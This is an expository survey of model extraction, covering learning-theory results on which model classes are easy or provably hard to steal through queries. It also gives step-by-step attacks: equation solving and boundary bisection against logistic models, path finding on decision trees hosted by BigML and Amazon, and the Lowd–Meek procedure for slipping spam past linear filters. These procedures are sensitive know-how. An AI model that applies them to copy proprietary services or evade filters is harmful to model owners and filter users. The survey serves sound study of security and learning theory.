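# Model classes provably easy or hard to steal through query access

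## What it means for a class of models to be easy or hard to steal

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. It became a practical problem when companies began to sell predictions online, charging per query and keeping the model's parameters secret. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) needed about nine cents' worth of queries, at Amazon's prices, to copy most of the linear classifiers they attacked (models that answer yes or no depending on which side of a flat boundary the input lies). Some attackers want to avoid the cost of training a model. Others, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, want a copy because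 its parameters make it much easier to search for inputs that fool the original, or to test whether a particular record was in its training data.

Model stealing is nearly the same problem that computational learning theory has studied since 1984, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which kinds of function a learner can efficiently reconstruct from examples of their inputs and outputs. Any learning algorithm that makes up its own inputs is already an extraction attack with the same number of queries, and a proof that no efficient learner exists also rules out every efficient attack with the same access and the same goal. Researchers have proved that efficient methods exist for stealing some classes of models and, assuming certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem, that none exist for others.

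### The extraction game

Chandrasekaran and colleagues set the problem up as a game between a model's owner and an attacker. The model class is public. It is a set of functions of one form, such as all linear functions of d numbers or all decision trees with at most s leaves (a decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests that ends in an answer). The owner puts one member of the class, the target, on a server, and the attacker doesn't know which member it is. In each round the attacker chooses an input and receives the target's output on it. This is a query, which learning theorists also call a membership query or label query. After a limited number of rounds, the attacker submits a function and wins if its error, by a measure fixed in advance, is at most some small ε. A method counts as an attack on the class only if it wins with high probability whichever member is the target.

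A method is efficient if its running time and number of queries are bounded by a polynomial in the input dimension, the size of the model and 1/ε. A class is easy if an efficient method exists and hard if none does. This definition is coarse, since a running time of n^10 counts as efficient but is useless in practice. It does separate methods that scale from methods that amount to trying every candidate. Linear functions of d numbers are among the easiest classes, because d + 1 well-chosen queries give d + 1 linear equations in the d + 1 unknown coefficients, and solving them recovers the target exactly.

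### A parity and a hidden string

Two toy classes show how much classes of the same size can differ in how hard they are to steal. Each contains 2^n functions that take n bits and return one bit.

A member of the parity class has a secret set S of positions and outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. The attacker sends the n unit vectors, which are the inputs with a single 1. The answer to the i-th unit vector is 1 exactly when position i is in S. If n = 4 and the answers are 1, 0, 1, 0, then S is {1, 3}, and the attacker has a copy that agrees with the target on all 16 inputs.

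Parities remain easy to steal even if the attacker cannot choose the inputs and sees only random examples, which are inputs drawn from a fixed distribution together with the target's outputs. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknown bits, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, uses parities to illustrate learning by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems. If the inputs are uniformly random, slightly more than n examples are enough with high probability. Two different parities agree on a random input with probability 1/2, so a wrong candidate matches all of n + k examples with probability 2^−(n+k). There are fewer than 2^n wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them matches is below 2^−k. For 100 bits, 110 examples fail to identify the parity less than once in a thousand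 attempts.

In the other class, the secret is one n-bit string, and the target outputs 1 on that string and 0 everywhere else. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, used an adversary argument to show that an exact copy can require 2^n − 1 queries. The adversary is a server that has not yet chosen a secret and returns 0 to every query while at least two strings remain untried. Each answer eliminates at most one string. While two remain, both are consistent with every answer so far, so an attacker who stops early can be wrong. For n = 40, that is more than a trillion queries, and a faster computer does not reduce the number.

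But the constant function 0 is wrong on only one input in 2^n, so if success means a small average error on uniformly random inputs, the attacker succeeds without making any queries. Angluin showed that approximate copying remains easy when the inputs follow some other, unknown distribution. The attacker draws a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. If one of them has output 1, its input is the secret. Otherwise the attacker guesses any string that has not appeared. By then every string with probability above ε/2 has very likely appeared, so the true secret and the guess each have probability at most ε/2, and mistaking one for the other causes an error of at most ε.

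A neural network can also contain a hidden string. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks of width 3k, with two layers of units, whose output is non-zero on at most a 1/p^k fraction of the input space, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. Copying such a network exactly therefore takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case. For 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so k = 10 gives about 10^24 queries.

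### The choices that change the verdict

Whether a class of models is easy to steal depends on what counts as success. Recovering the exact weights is impossible for most neural networks, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, each hidden unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 leaves every output of the network unchanged. The strictest sensible goal is therefore exact extraction, which means producing a copy that agrees with the target on every input. Approximate extraction requires only a small average error under a stated distribution of inputs, and the choice of distribution can determine whether a copy succeeds. The constant 0 closely approximates the hidden-string function on uniform inputs, but its average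 error is large if half the inputs are the secret string.

Choosing inputs also helps an attacker, by an amount that depends on the class. If a target on the interval from 0 to 1 switches from "no" to "yes" at an unknown point, locating the switch to within one part in a million takes on the order of a million random examples, or about 20 chosen ones by repeated halving. Both counts are polynomial in 1/ε. The gap is wider for juntas, functions that depend on only k of their n input bits. An attacker who has two inputs with different outputs can change one into the other, half of the differing bits at a time, and isolate a bit that matters after about log n queries. Repeating this takes time polynomial in n and 2^k. According to Servedio, the best known method from uniform random examples takes time around n^(0.6k), which is not polynomial when k grows with n. *Limitations of Membership Queries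 in Testable Learning* (2025) lists a similar gap for decision trees.

Chosen queries do not always help. They make polynomial-size DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs, such as "(a and b) or (not a and c)") easy to steal if the copy only has to do well on uniformly random bits, but this advantage disappears if it has to do well under every distribution. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) builds on a theorem of Angluin and Kharitonov, which shows that if a suitably strong one-way function exists (one that is easy to compute and hard to invert), DNF formulas are either efficiently learnable from random examples alone or not efficiently learnable even with queries.

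How hard a class is to steal also depends on the form the copy may take. A proper learner must output a member of the target's own class, while an improper one may output any function that is efficient to evaluate. For DNF formulas with three terms, finding a formula that fits a set of random examples is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, so an efficient proper learner would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which almost nobody expects. But every three-term DNF can be rewritten as an AND of ORs with at most three entries each, and an improper learner can produce a copy in that form in polynomial time. A thief has little reason to care about the copy's form, so stopping one would require hardness for improper learning.

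The depth at which networks become provably hard to learn can depend on whether inputs are bits or real numbers. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) studied ReLU networks that the learner sees only through random examples. They assumed that learning with rounding is hard, which means roughly that rounded linear equations modulo q are hard to tell from random ones. They proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer on uniform bits, but their proof needed two layers for Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate is an independent normal random number. A network that encodes a hard problem on the corners of a cube also has outputs at the points in between, and the second layer prevents those outputs from revealing the solution.

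The last choice is what the server returns. A classifier usually computes a numerical score for each class and announces the class with the highest score. An attacker who sees only the label cannot determine the scores. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that adding the same affine function to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged. Success therefore has to mean agreement on labels. Noise in the outputs also matters. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from random Gaussian examples when the outputs carry a little Gaussian noise. The proof assumes the hardness of continuous learning with errors, a real-valued relative of a standard cryptographic problem.

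### Information and running time

In the hidden-string example, the attacker lacks information because the answers fit too many candidates, and unlimited computing time would not change that. Proving this kind of limit requires no unproved assumptions, but such limits mostly disappear when an approximate copy is good enough.

The reason is a short calculation. Suppose the class has N members, and the attacker draws m random examples and then searches the whole class for a member that fits all of them. Call a member bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad member fits a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad members, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). To push this down to a failure probability δ, it is enough to take

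m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If b bits suffice to describe any member of the class, the class has N ≤ 2^b members, and ln N is at most about 0.7b. A model that takes a million bits to write down needs about 69 million random examples for 1% error with 99% confidence. The number of examples grows only in proportion to the model's length in bits. The main obstacle is the search through up to 2^1,000,000 candidates.

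As Servedio notes, the argument covers even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. If such a class is hard to copy approximately, the difficulty must lie in the running time, and nobody can yet prove that kind of difficulty without assumptions. If P equaled NP, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, then finding a circuit that fits the examples would be quick too, and the class would be easy. Every hardness proof for it must therefore assume at least that P and NP differ. Proofs that cover improper copies assume more, typically that some problem is hard on randomly drawn instances, as cryptography also requires. The existence of one-way functions is among the weakest assumptions in use. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates the result that this assumption is enough to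 imply that, for some classes of polynomial-size circuits, no efficient learner does even slightly better than guessing on uniform inputs.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) studies a class of neural networks with two hidden layers. A secret vector of N numbers modulo a prime determines each network. Exhaustive search can identify the secret from a number of random examples proportional to N. But if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner can identify it from random examples, even on a quantum computer.

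Restricting the algorithm is one way to get bounds on running time without assumptions. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm requests averages of quantities over the data and receives them with a small error, without seeing individual examples. Noisy gradient descent works similarly from averaged gradients. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that SQ algorithms need exponentially many requests to learn parities. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average that reveals much about one reveals almost nothing about most of the others. Gaussian elimination, which uses the exact value of each example, solves the same problem quickly. An SQ bound is therefore good evidence that the usual training methods will fail, but only weak evidence that every method will. Chen and colleagues proved an SQ bound for ReLU networks with two hidden layers that rules out almost all the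 techniques then known for provably learning networks. They also gave a separate proof from LWR, because algorithms outside the SQ family, such as those that search lattices for short vectors, had recently solved other learning problems.

### Only a class can be hard

No single function can be proved hard to steal, because a program that makes no queries and simply prints that function is an efficient and flawless attack on it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) make this point about learning in general in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. A real attacker would not know which program to run, but a hardness proof has to account for every efficient program, including this one. A theorem that a class is hard therefore means that every efficient method fails on some member of the class, and that member may differ from one method to the next.

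Cryptographic proofs usually establish a stronger guarantee. If the owner selects a member of the class by drawing a secret key at random, every efficient attack fails for all but a negligible share of the keys. The main tool is the pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one, even with queries of its choice. The hardness still depends on the attacker not knowing the key, and no individual function in the family is hard to steal by itself.

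A hardness theorem about one fixed function must also fix the learning algorithm. Shoshani and Shamir prove such a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. On any fixed parity of more than modest size, this procedure makes no useful progress unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits that the parity involves. The result applies only to this training procedure, and the parity is still trivial to copy by other means.

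A method that can steal every model in a class can also steal every model in any subclass, as long as the copy can take any form. A class is therefore hard if any of its subclasses is hard. This means large classes tend to be hard, though they may still contain large easy subclasses. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) make a related point in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*: learning unrestricted polynomial-size circuits is intractable under cryptographic conjectures, whereas more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

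In the table below, copies are approximate and may take any efficient form unless otherwise noted. A dash means the result needs no unproved assumption.

| Model class | What the attacker gets | Verdict | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions of d numbers | Chosen queries, numerical outputs | Easy: exact copy from d + 1 queries | – | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| Parities of n bits | Chosen queries or random examples | Easy, exact on uniform inputs | – | Servedio |
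| One hidden n-bit string | Chosen queries | Exact copy: up to 2^n − 1 queries | – | Angluin |
| One hidden n-bit string | Random examples, any distribution | Easy | – | Angluin |
| Decision trees | Chosen queries, uniform bits | Easy | – | Servedio |
| Decision trees | Random examples, uniform bits | Hard for SQ algorithms | – | *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* |
| DNF formulas | Chosen queries, uniform bits | Easy | – | Servedio |
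| DNF formulas | Chosen queries and random examples, any distribution | Hard | Strong one-way functions exist, and random k-SAT formulas (large random logic puzzles) are hard to refute | *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* |
| ReLU networks, one hidden layer | Chosen queries, Gaussian inputs for the error | Easy | – | Chen and colleagues |
| ReLU networks, one hidden layer, noisy outputs | Random Gaussian examples | Hard | Continuous learning with errors | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* |
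| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Random Gaussian examples | Hard | LWR; none for SQ algorithms | Chen and colleagues |
| ReLU networks, some larger constant number of hidden layers | Chosen queries, Gaussian inputs for the error | Hard | Learning with errors (noisy linear equations modulo q), or decisional Diffie–Hellman (a problem related to discrete logarithms) | Chen and colleagues |
| All polynomial-size Boolean circuits | Chosen queries, uniform bits | Hard | One-way functions exist | Servedio |

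## Linear classifiers and logistic regression: solving equations and searching for the boundary

The d + 1 queries that recover a linear function also recover a logistic regression, although its outputs are not linear in the input. Logistic regression is a standard model for yes-or-no predictions. It computes a score w·x + b from the input x, a vector of weights w and a bias b, and returns the probability of "yes":

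p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Solving for the score gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b,

where log is the natural logarithm. An attacker who receives p can compute the left-hand side, so each answer becomes a linear equation in the d weights and the bias. Any d + 1 queries determine all of them, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

For example, a hidden model might have w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. At the origin the server returns about 0.622, and log(0.622/0.378) is about 0.5, which is b. At (1, 0) it returns 0.924, which corresponds to a score of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. At (0, 1) it returns 0.378, a score of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker can choose all three inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

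Softmax regression extends the model to c classes. Each class i has its own weights w_i and bias b_i, and its probability is proportional to e^(w_i·x + b_i). Dividing two probabilities removes the unknown constant of proportionality:

log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j).

So d + 1 queries reveal every difference between the classes' parameters. No query can reveal more, because adding the same vector to every w_i and the same number to every b_i multiplies all the exponentials by a common factor, which cancels when the model makes the probabilities sum to 1. This leaves d + 1 of the c(d + 1) parameters free, so the attacker can set the first class's weights and bias to zero and still have an exact copy.

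Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this algebra against commercial services, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. In local tests on yes-or-no models, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. They also extracted a ten-class model of handwritten digits, with 64 input features, from Amazon's service in 650 queries. The attack took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input. They treated the softmax equations as non-linear and solved them numerically, using one query per parameter. With precise outputs, the ratios above would have reduced the 650 queries to 65.

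Amazon's default settings made the attack slightly harder. The service sorted each numerical feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight, without telling users where the bins began and ended. Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time to find the values where the output jumped. Amazon also treated missing features as zero, which let the attackers isolate single weights. Extracting a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, again with full agreement. The service and prices date from 2016, but the equations hold for any server that returns precise probabilities from a logistic model.

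### Labels only: bisecting to the boundary

An obvious defence is to return only the label, "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. Each answer then carries a single bit, and the attacker has to search for the boundary, the set of points where w·x + b = 0.

The search starts from one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". The line segment between them crosses the boundary once. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each boundary point gives one equation, w·x + b = 0, and d such points in general position determine w and b up to a common factor.

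In the two-dimensional example, the origin has label "yes" and (0, 1) has label "no". Bisection between them converges to (0, 0.5), and bisection between the origin and (−1, 0) converges to (−0.25, 0). The line through these two points is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, and the label at the origin shows which side is "yes". When the server returns only labels, the scale stays unknown because other parameters, such as weights of (20, −10) with a bias of 5, give the same line.

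The search takes about d·log(1/ε) queries in total to reach precision ε, and no other search can use far fewer. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) explain why this holds for Gaussian inputs. Describing a halfspace (learning theorists' term for a linear classifier) to within error ε takes about d·log(1/ε) bits, and each label supplies only one bit.

In practice, hiding the probabilities made theft take more queries but didn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 label-only queries on average for their yes-or-no models, 50 times as many as with probabilities. A cruder method, which repeatedly trained a copy and queried the points where the copy was least certain, reached over 99% agreement with the original using 827 queries. Later algorithms use queries more efficiently. The nine-cent attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900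 labels to recover a 64-dimensional classifier to within 10^−4, close to the roughly 850 given by the formula d·log₂(1/ε).

Random wrong answers do not stop the attack either. When the server flipped 40% of its labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues still recovered the same classifier with 36,546 queries, for $3.65. They had more trouble with a server that answered each query with a slightly different model, drawn from a distribution of accurate ones. That randomization puts most of the wrong labels close to the boundary, where a bisecting attacker looks. The query-choosing algorithms failed against it, but ordinary learning from random examples still worked.

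Bisection also needs a starting point on each side of the boundary. If "yes" has probability p under the input distribution, an attacker who samples at random needs about 1/p queries to see one. Without noise, an attacker can find one sooner by querying points very far from the origin, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that even tiny amounts of noise can make such answers useless. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time on Gaussian inputs and tolerates wrong labels, though its error may be a constant factor above the best possible. It uses about min(1/p, 1/ε) queries to find the rare class and then d times a power of log(1/ε) to locate the boundary. The search for the rare class is capped at about 1/ε queries because answering "no" everywhere is accurate enough when p is below ε. An attacker who already has a few examples of the rare class, such as known spam messages, can skip most of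 this search.

A copy with nearly the right boundary can still make many mistakes if most of the inputs lie very close to that boundary. In *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020), Hopkins, Kane and colleagues solved this problem for every input distribution. Their method applies a linear transformation to the unlabelled points that moves many of them away from the boundary relative to the rest. It can label a fraction k/d of the points with about k queries, for some k that depends on the target, and it repeats the process on the remainder. The total is again about d·log(1/ε) queries, up to factors logarithmic in d.

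### What rounding costs the attacker

A label is a probability rounded to zero decimal places, but a server can also round to a few places. If the example server rounds to two, it returns 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Solving the equations then gives weights of about (1.95, −0.98) and a bias of 0.49, so the copy has almost the same boundary as the original. Rounding causes larger errors at extreme scores. A score of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975, which the server reports as 1.00, making the logarithm infinite. Inputs whose probabilities are near one half therefore work better for the attacker.

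Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence on softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it was still far more accurate than their label-only methods with the same number of queries.

An attacker can use bisection to recover the parameters even when the probabilities are coarsely rounded. For example, the output switches from 0.62 to 0.63 where the unrounded probability is 0.625, so the score there is log(0.625/0.375), or about 0.511. Bisection can locate such a point to any precision ε, which gives the equation w·x + b ≈ 0.511. Equations from two different switching values also determine the scale of w and b, which labels alone do not. Each equation takes about log(1/ε) queries, instead of the one needed without rounding.

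### Evading a filter without copying it

Some attackers do not need the whole boundary. A spammer, for example, only needs a message that passes the filter and still sells the product. Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized this weaker goal in *Adversarial Learning*. The attacker has an ideal message, which the filter blocks, and a cost for changing each of its features. The attacker succeeds by finding a message that the filter accepts and whose total cost is close to the lowest possible.

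For linear filters with continuous features, Lowd and Meek gave an efficient method that starts from one blocked and one accepted input:

1. Change the blocked input into the accepted one, a feature at a time, until the label flips. The feature changed last must have a non-zero weight, which serves as the unit for all the others.
2. Bisect along that feature to reach the boundary, then step back from it by one unit.
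3. From there, vary each other feature in turn until the label flips. A feature that has to move by four units has a quarter of the reference weight.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter accepts the result.

Changing one feature is enough in the last step because the attacker could replace any change to another feature with a lower-cost change to the best one. The result has a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε the attacker chooses.

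Real spam filters often have Boolean features, such as whether a given word is present. Line searches are impossible on these features because they have no intermediate values. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete even to decide whether a given feature can ever change the label. Their proof gives that feature a weight between 0 and 1 and the other features whole-number weights. The feature can then change the label only if some subset of the whole numbers adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset is a classic hard problem.

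An attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, at least when all changes count equally. The attacker starts from an accepted message and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If a message with fewer than half as many changes would also pass, its most useful change must be worth more than the two least useful changes in the current message. The attacker can then replace those two with that one, so the search has not finished.

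Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the disguised message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of queries was between 9,000 and 25,000 with a list of 1,000 words, and between 119,000 and 261,000 with 23,000 words. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words in the message body never flipped the label.

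### When the inputs are bits

Bisection depends on being able to query the points between two inputs. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, recount a simple example in which n points lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner who may query only those n points can be forced to try them all. If the learner may query anywhere in the plane, on the order of log n queries are enough. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, express the same gap in terms of the error ε. In two dimensions, a learner restricted to a pool of sampled points needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while an unrestricted one needs on the order of log(1/ε).

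If a server accepts only bits, an attacker can query only the corners of a cube. Because these corners all lie on a sphere, a halfspace can isolate any corner v. It gives weight 1 to the positions where v has a 1 and weight −1 to the others, and its threshold is the number of ones in v. For v = (1, 0, 1), the rule x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 is true only at v. The class of halfspaces on n bits therefore contains every hidden-string function, so an exact copy can require all 2^n queries.

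This is a worst case, and other halfspaces are much easier to identify. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, study how many labelled corners a helpful teacher must show to rule out every other halfspace. The number ranges from n + 1 to 2^n. Rules such as "x₁, or else both x₂ and x₃" need only n + 1, while the constant "no" needs every corner, because another halfspace could be "yes" at any single corner left out.

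Limiting the size of the weights does not make the class easy if they can be negative. According to *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014), weights of −1, 0 and 1 already force an attacker to make nearly 2^n queries. If the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, switching a bit on can never turn a "yes" into a "no", so an arbitrary input can no longer be the only one with its label. Abasi and colleagues found a method that learns this class exactly with n^O(t) queries, which is polynomial for any fixed t.

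Slightly more access also removes the obstacle. If the server evaluates fractional inputs, the method of Hopkins and colleagues can label all 2^n corners of the cube with about n² queries, up to logarithmic factors. If it returns precise probabilities, the equation-solving attack works unchanged, because the origin and the unit vectors are corners of the cube.

Counterexamples, inputs on which the attacker's current copy is wrong, would also help. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) describes Winnow2, an algorithm that learns halfspaces on bits exactly from counterexamples alone. If the absolute values of the whole-number weights sum to at most W, the number of counterexamples it needs is polynomial in W and proportional to log n. For an isolated corner, W is n, so even the hardest targets above would be easy. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues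 found no commercial prediction service that answers requests for counterexamples.

Random examples are enough for an approximate copy. Each "yes" example gives the inequality w·x + b ≥ 1 in the unknown weights and bias, and each "no" example gives w·x + b ≤ −1. Shifting the true boundary slightly and rescaling always produces this gap on a finite set of examples. Linear programming, the standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution in polynomial time. Hopkins and colleagues cite the classical result that, for any distribution of inputs, (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, make every solution accurate to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The counting argument used earlier for finite classes gives a cruder but explicit figure. There are at most 2^(n²) halfspaces on n bits, so for 100 bits, about 700,000 random examples guarantee at most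 1% error with 99% confidence.

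## Decision trees: recovering them with chosen inputs

A linear classifier has a single boundary, so every point an attacker finds on it helps determine the same d + 1 numbers. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf. The edges of one box reveal little about boxes elsewhere, so the attacker has to find every box.

### Following paths by their confidence scores

Many prediction services return a confidence score along with the label. In a tree, all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, and different leaves often get different ones. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together as a name for the leaf. Their path-finding attack has four steps:

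1. Send an arbitrary input and record the leaf's name.
2. Vary one feature at a time, holding the others fixed. For a categorical feature, such as colour, try every value. For a numerical feature, query both ends of its range and bisect wherever the name changes, to locate the thresholds.
3. Record the values that leave the name unchanged, which are the conditions for reaching this leaf. Save one input for every new name.
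4. Repeat from each saved input until no new names appear.

For example, if the first input has size 50 and colour red, bisection on size might show that the name changes at 40 and 60. If every other colour gives a different name, the rule for this leaf is "red, with size above 40 and at most 60".

If all the leaves have different names, the attack finds every leaf. Suppose it missed one. Of the visited leaves, take the one whose path from the root matches the missing leaf's path for the most steps. The two paths split at a test of some feature. When the attack varies that feature in an input that reached the visited leaf, it reaches a leaf on the other side of the test, whose path matches the missing leaf's path for at least one more step. This contradicts the choice of visited leaf. For a tree with m leaves and d yes-no features, the attack takes about m·d queries.

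Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on eight public trees from BigML, a service that let owners charge for each prediction. A tree with 26 leaves, which rated loan applicants, took 1,722 queries. A tree with 318 leaves, which predicted a US state from tax records, took 101,057. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and answered from the node where the computation stopped. An attacker could start with an empty input, fill in one feature at a time to see which one the root tests, and then work down the tree. This reduced the counts to 1,150 and 29,609. The top-down attack recovered the 26-leaf tree exactly in under eleven minutes when run online against BigML.

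The attack has trouble when leaves share a name, because the attacker can't see when an input moves from one to the other. One tree with 193 leaves had only 28 distinct names, and its copy agreed with the original on 86% of uniformly random inputs, although the version of the attack that uses inputs with missing features still reached 100%. Rounding confidence scores is also a better defence here than it was for logistic regression, because it gives more leaves the same name. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees.

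When a server returns only one of two labels, the attacker can't distinguish leaves that share a label. Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees in this setting, and no efficient attack can guarantee an exact copy of every tree from labels alone. A tree with n + 1 leaves can compare the input with a secret n-bit string one bit at a time and output "no" at the first mismatch. This is the hidden-string function, so an exact copy can take 2^n − 1 label queries. If every leaf had its own confidence score, path finding would recover the same string with about n² queries.

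### Fourier search: an approximate copy from labels

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour showed in 1991 that labels are enough to build an approximate copy of a decision tree. The inputs are n-bit strings, and the copy has to match the tree on most uniformly random inputs. Their method treats the tree as a weighted sum of parities and searches for the few with large weights.

The method is easier to follow with bits written as 1 and −1. The parity of a set S of positions is then the product of the bits in S, written χ_S(x). Every function f with values 1 and −1 is a weighted sum of the 2^n parities in exactly one way. The weight of χ_S is called the Fourier coefficient of S, and it equals the average

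f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)] = 2·Pr[f(x) = χ_S(x)] − 1

over uniformly random x. It is 0 if f agrees with the parity half the time, and 1 if f always agrees. The squares of all the coefficients sum to 1.

Take the tree "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", which outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = −1. Its expansion is

f = ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

Setting x₁ to 1 makes the x₃ terms cancel and leaves x₂. Setting it to −1 leaves x₃.

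A tree with s leaves has coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most s. The proof that Trevisan (2004) gives in *Learning Decision Trees* takes one leaf at a time. In the example, one leaf outputs 1 on the inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The function that equals 1 on those inputs and 0 elsewhere is

¼(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂,

and the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 1. A leaf at depth d gives 2^d terms of size 2^−d, which also sum to 1. The tree is the sum of its leaves' functions, and adding them can only cancel terms, so the total is at most s. The example has four leaves and a total of 2. The argument needs every input to reach exactly one leaf, and it fails for DNF formulas, whose terms can overlap.

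Because of this bound, a few large coefficients describe the tree well. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*, keep only those of absolute value at least ε/s. There are at most s²/ε of them, because their absolute values sum to at most s. The mean squared difference between f and the shortened sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, which is at most (ε/s)·s = ε. The copy outputs the sign of the shortened sum. Wherever that sign is wrong, the squared difference is at least 1, so the copy errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

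The attacker still has to find the large coefficients among 2^n. Kushilevitz and Mansour used a search much like one that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin had designed for cryptography. The search branches on whether S contains each variable in turn. After k variables, each branch represents all the sets S whose members among the first k variables are exactly P, and its weight is the sum of f̂(S)² over those sets. The weights on each level sum to 1, so only a few branches can be heavy, and the search discards the light ones.

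A branch can contain exponentially many coefficients, but the attacker can estimate its weight without computing any of them. The attacker draws one random ending z for the last n − k bits and two independent random beginnings, y and y′. The weight of the branch is the average of

f(y, z)·χ_P(y)·f(y′, z)·χ_P(y′).

For a fixed ending z, averaging f(y, z)·χ_P(y) over y cancels every parity whose first part is not P. Squaring what remains and averaging over all endings gives the sum of the squared coefficients in the branch. The second beginning supplies the other factor of the square. In the example, the branch of sets containing x₁ has weight ½, because the expression always equals 1 when x₂ and x₃ differ and averages to 0 when they agree.

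The two queries in each pair have the same last n − k bits. Early in the search, an attacker who cannot choose inputs will almost certainly never see such a pair, because two random 100-bit examples agree on their last 99 bits with probability 2^−99.

*Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026) finds every coefficient of size at least θ by estimating each branch's weight to within θ²/4 and discarding the branch if the estimate is below 3θ²/4. This keeps every branch that contains such a coefficient, and at most 2/θ² branches survive on any level. Suppose θ = ½ and the example tree has 97 more input bits that it ignores. Two branches survive the first level and four survive each later one. The search estimates 790 weights in all, although there are 2^100 coefficients.

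The guaranteed number of queries is polynomial but large. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) cites a version of the search that makes about n/θ² queries, up to logarithmic factors. For 50 bits, 100 leaves and 1% error, θ is 0.0001 and n/θ² is five billion. Shallow trees need far fewer queries, and the attacker can copy them exactly. The coefficients of a tree of depth d are multiples of 2^−d, so the attacker can round good estimates to the true values. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) reports that a randomized algorithm by Feldman needed about 2^(2d)·log n queries for this, and reduces the number further.

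### Any input distribution, with counterexamples

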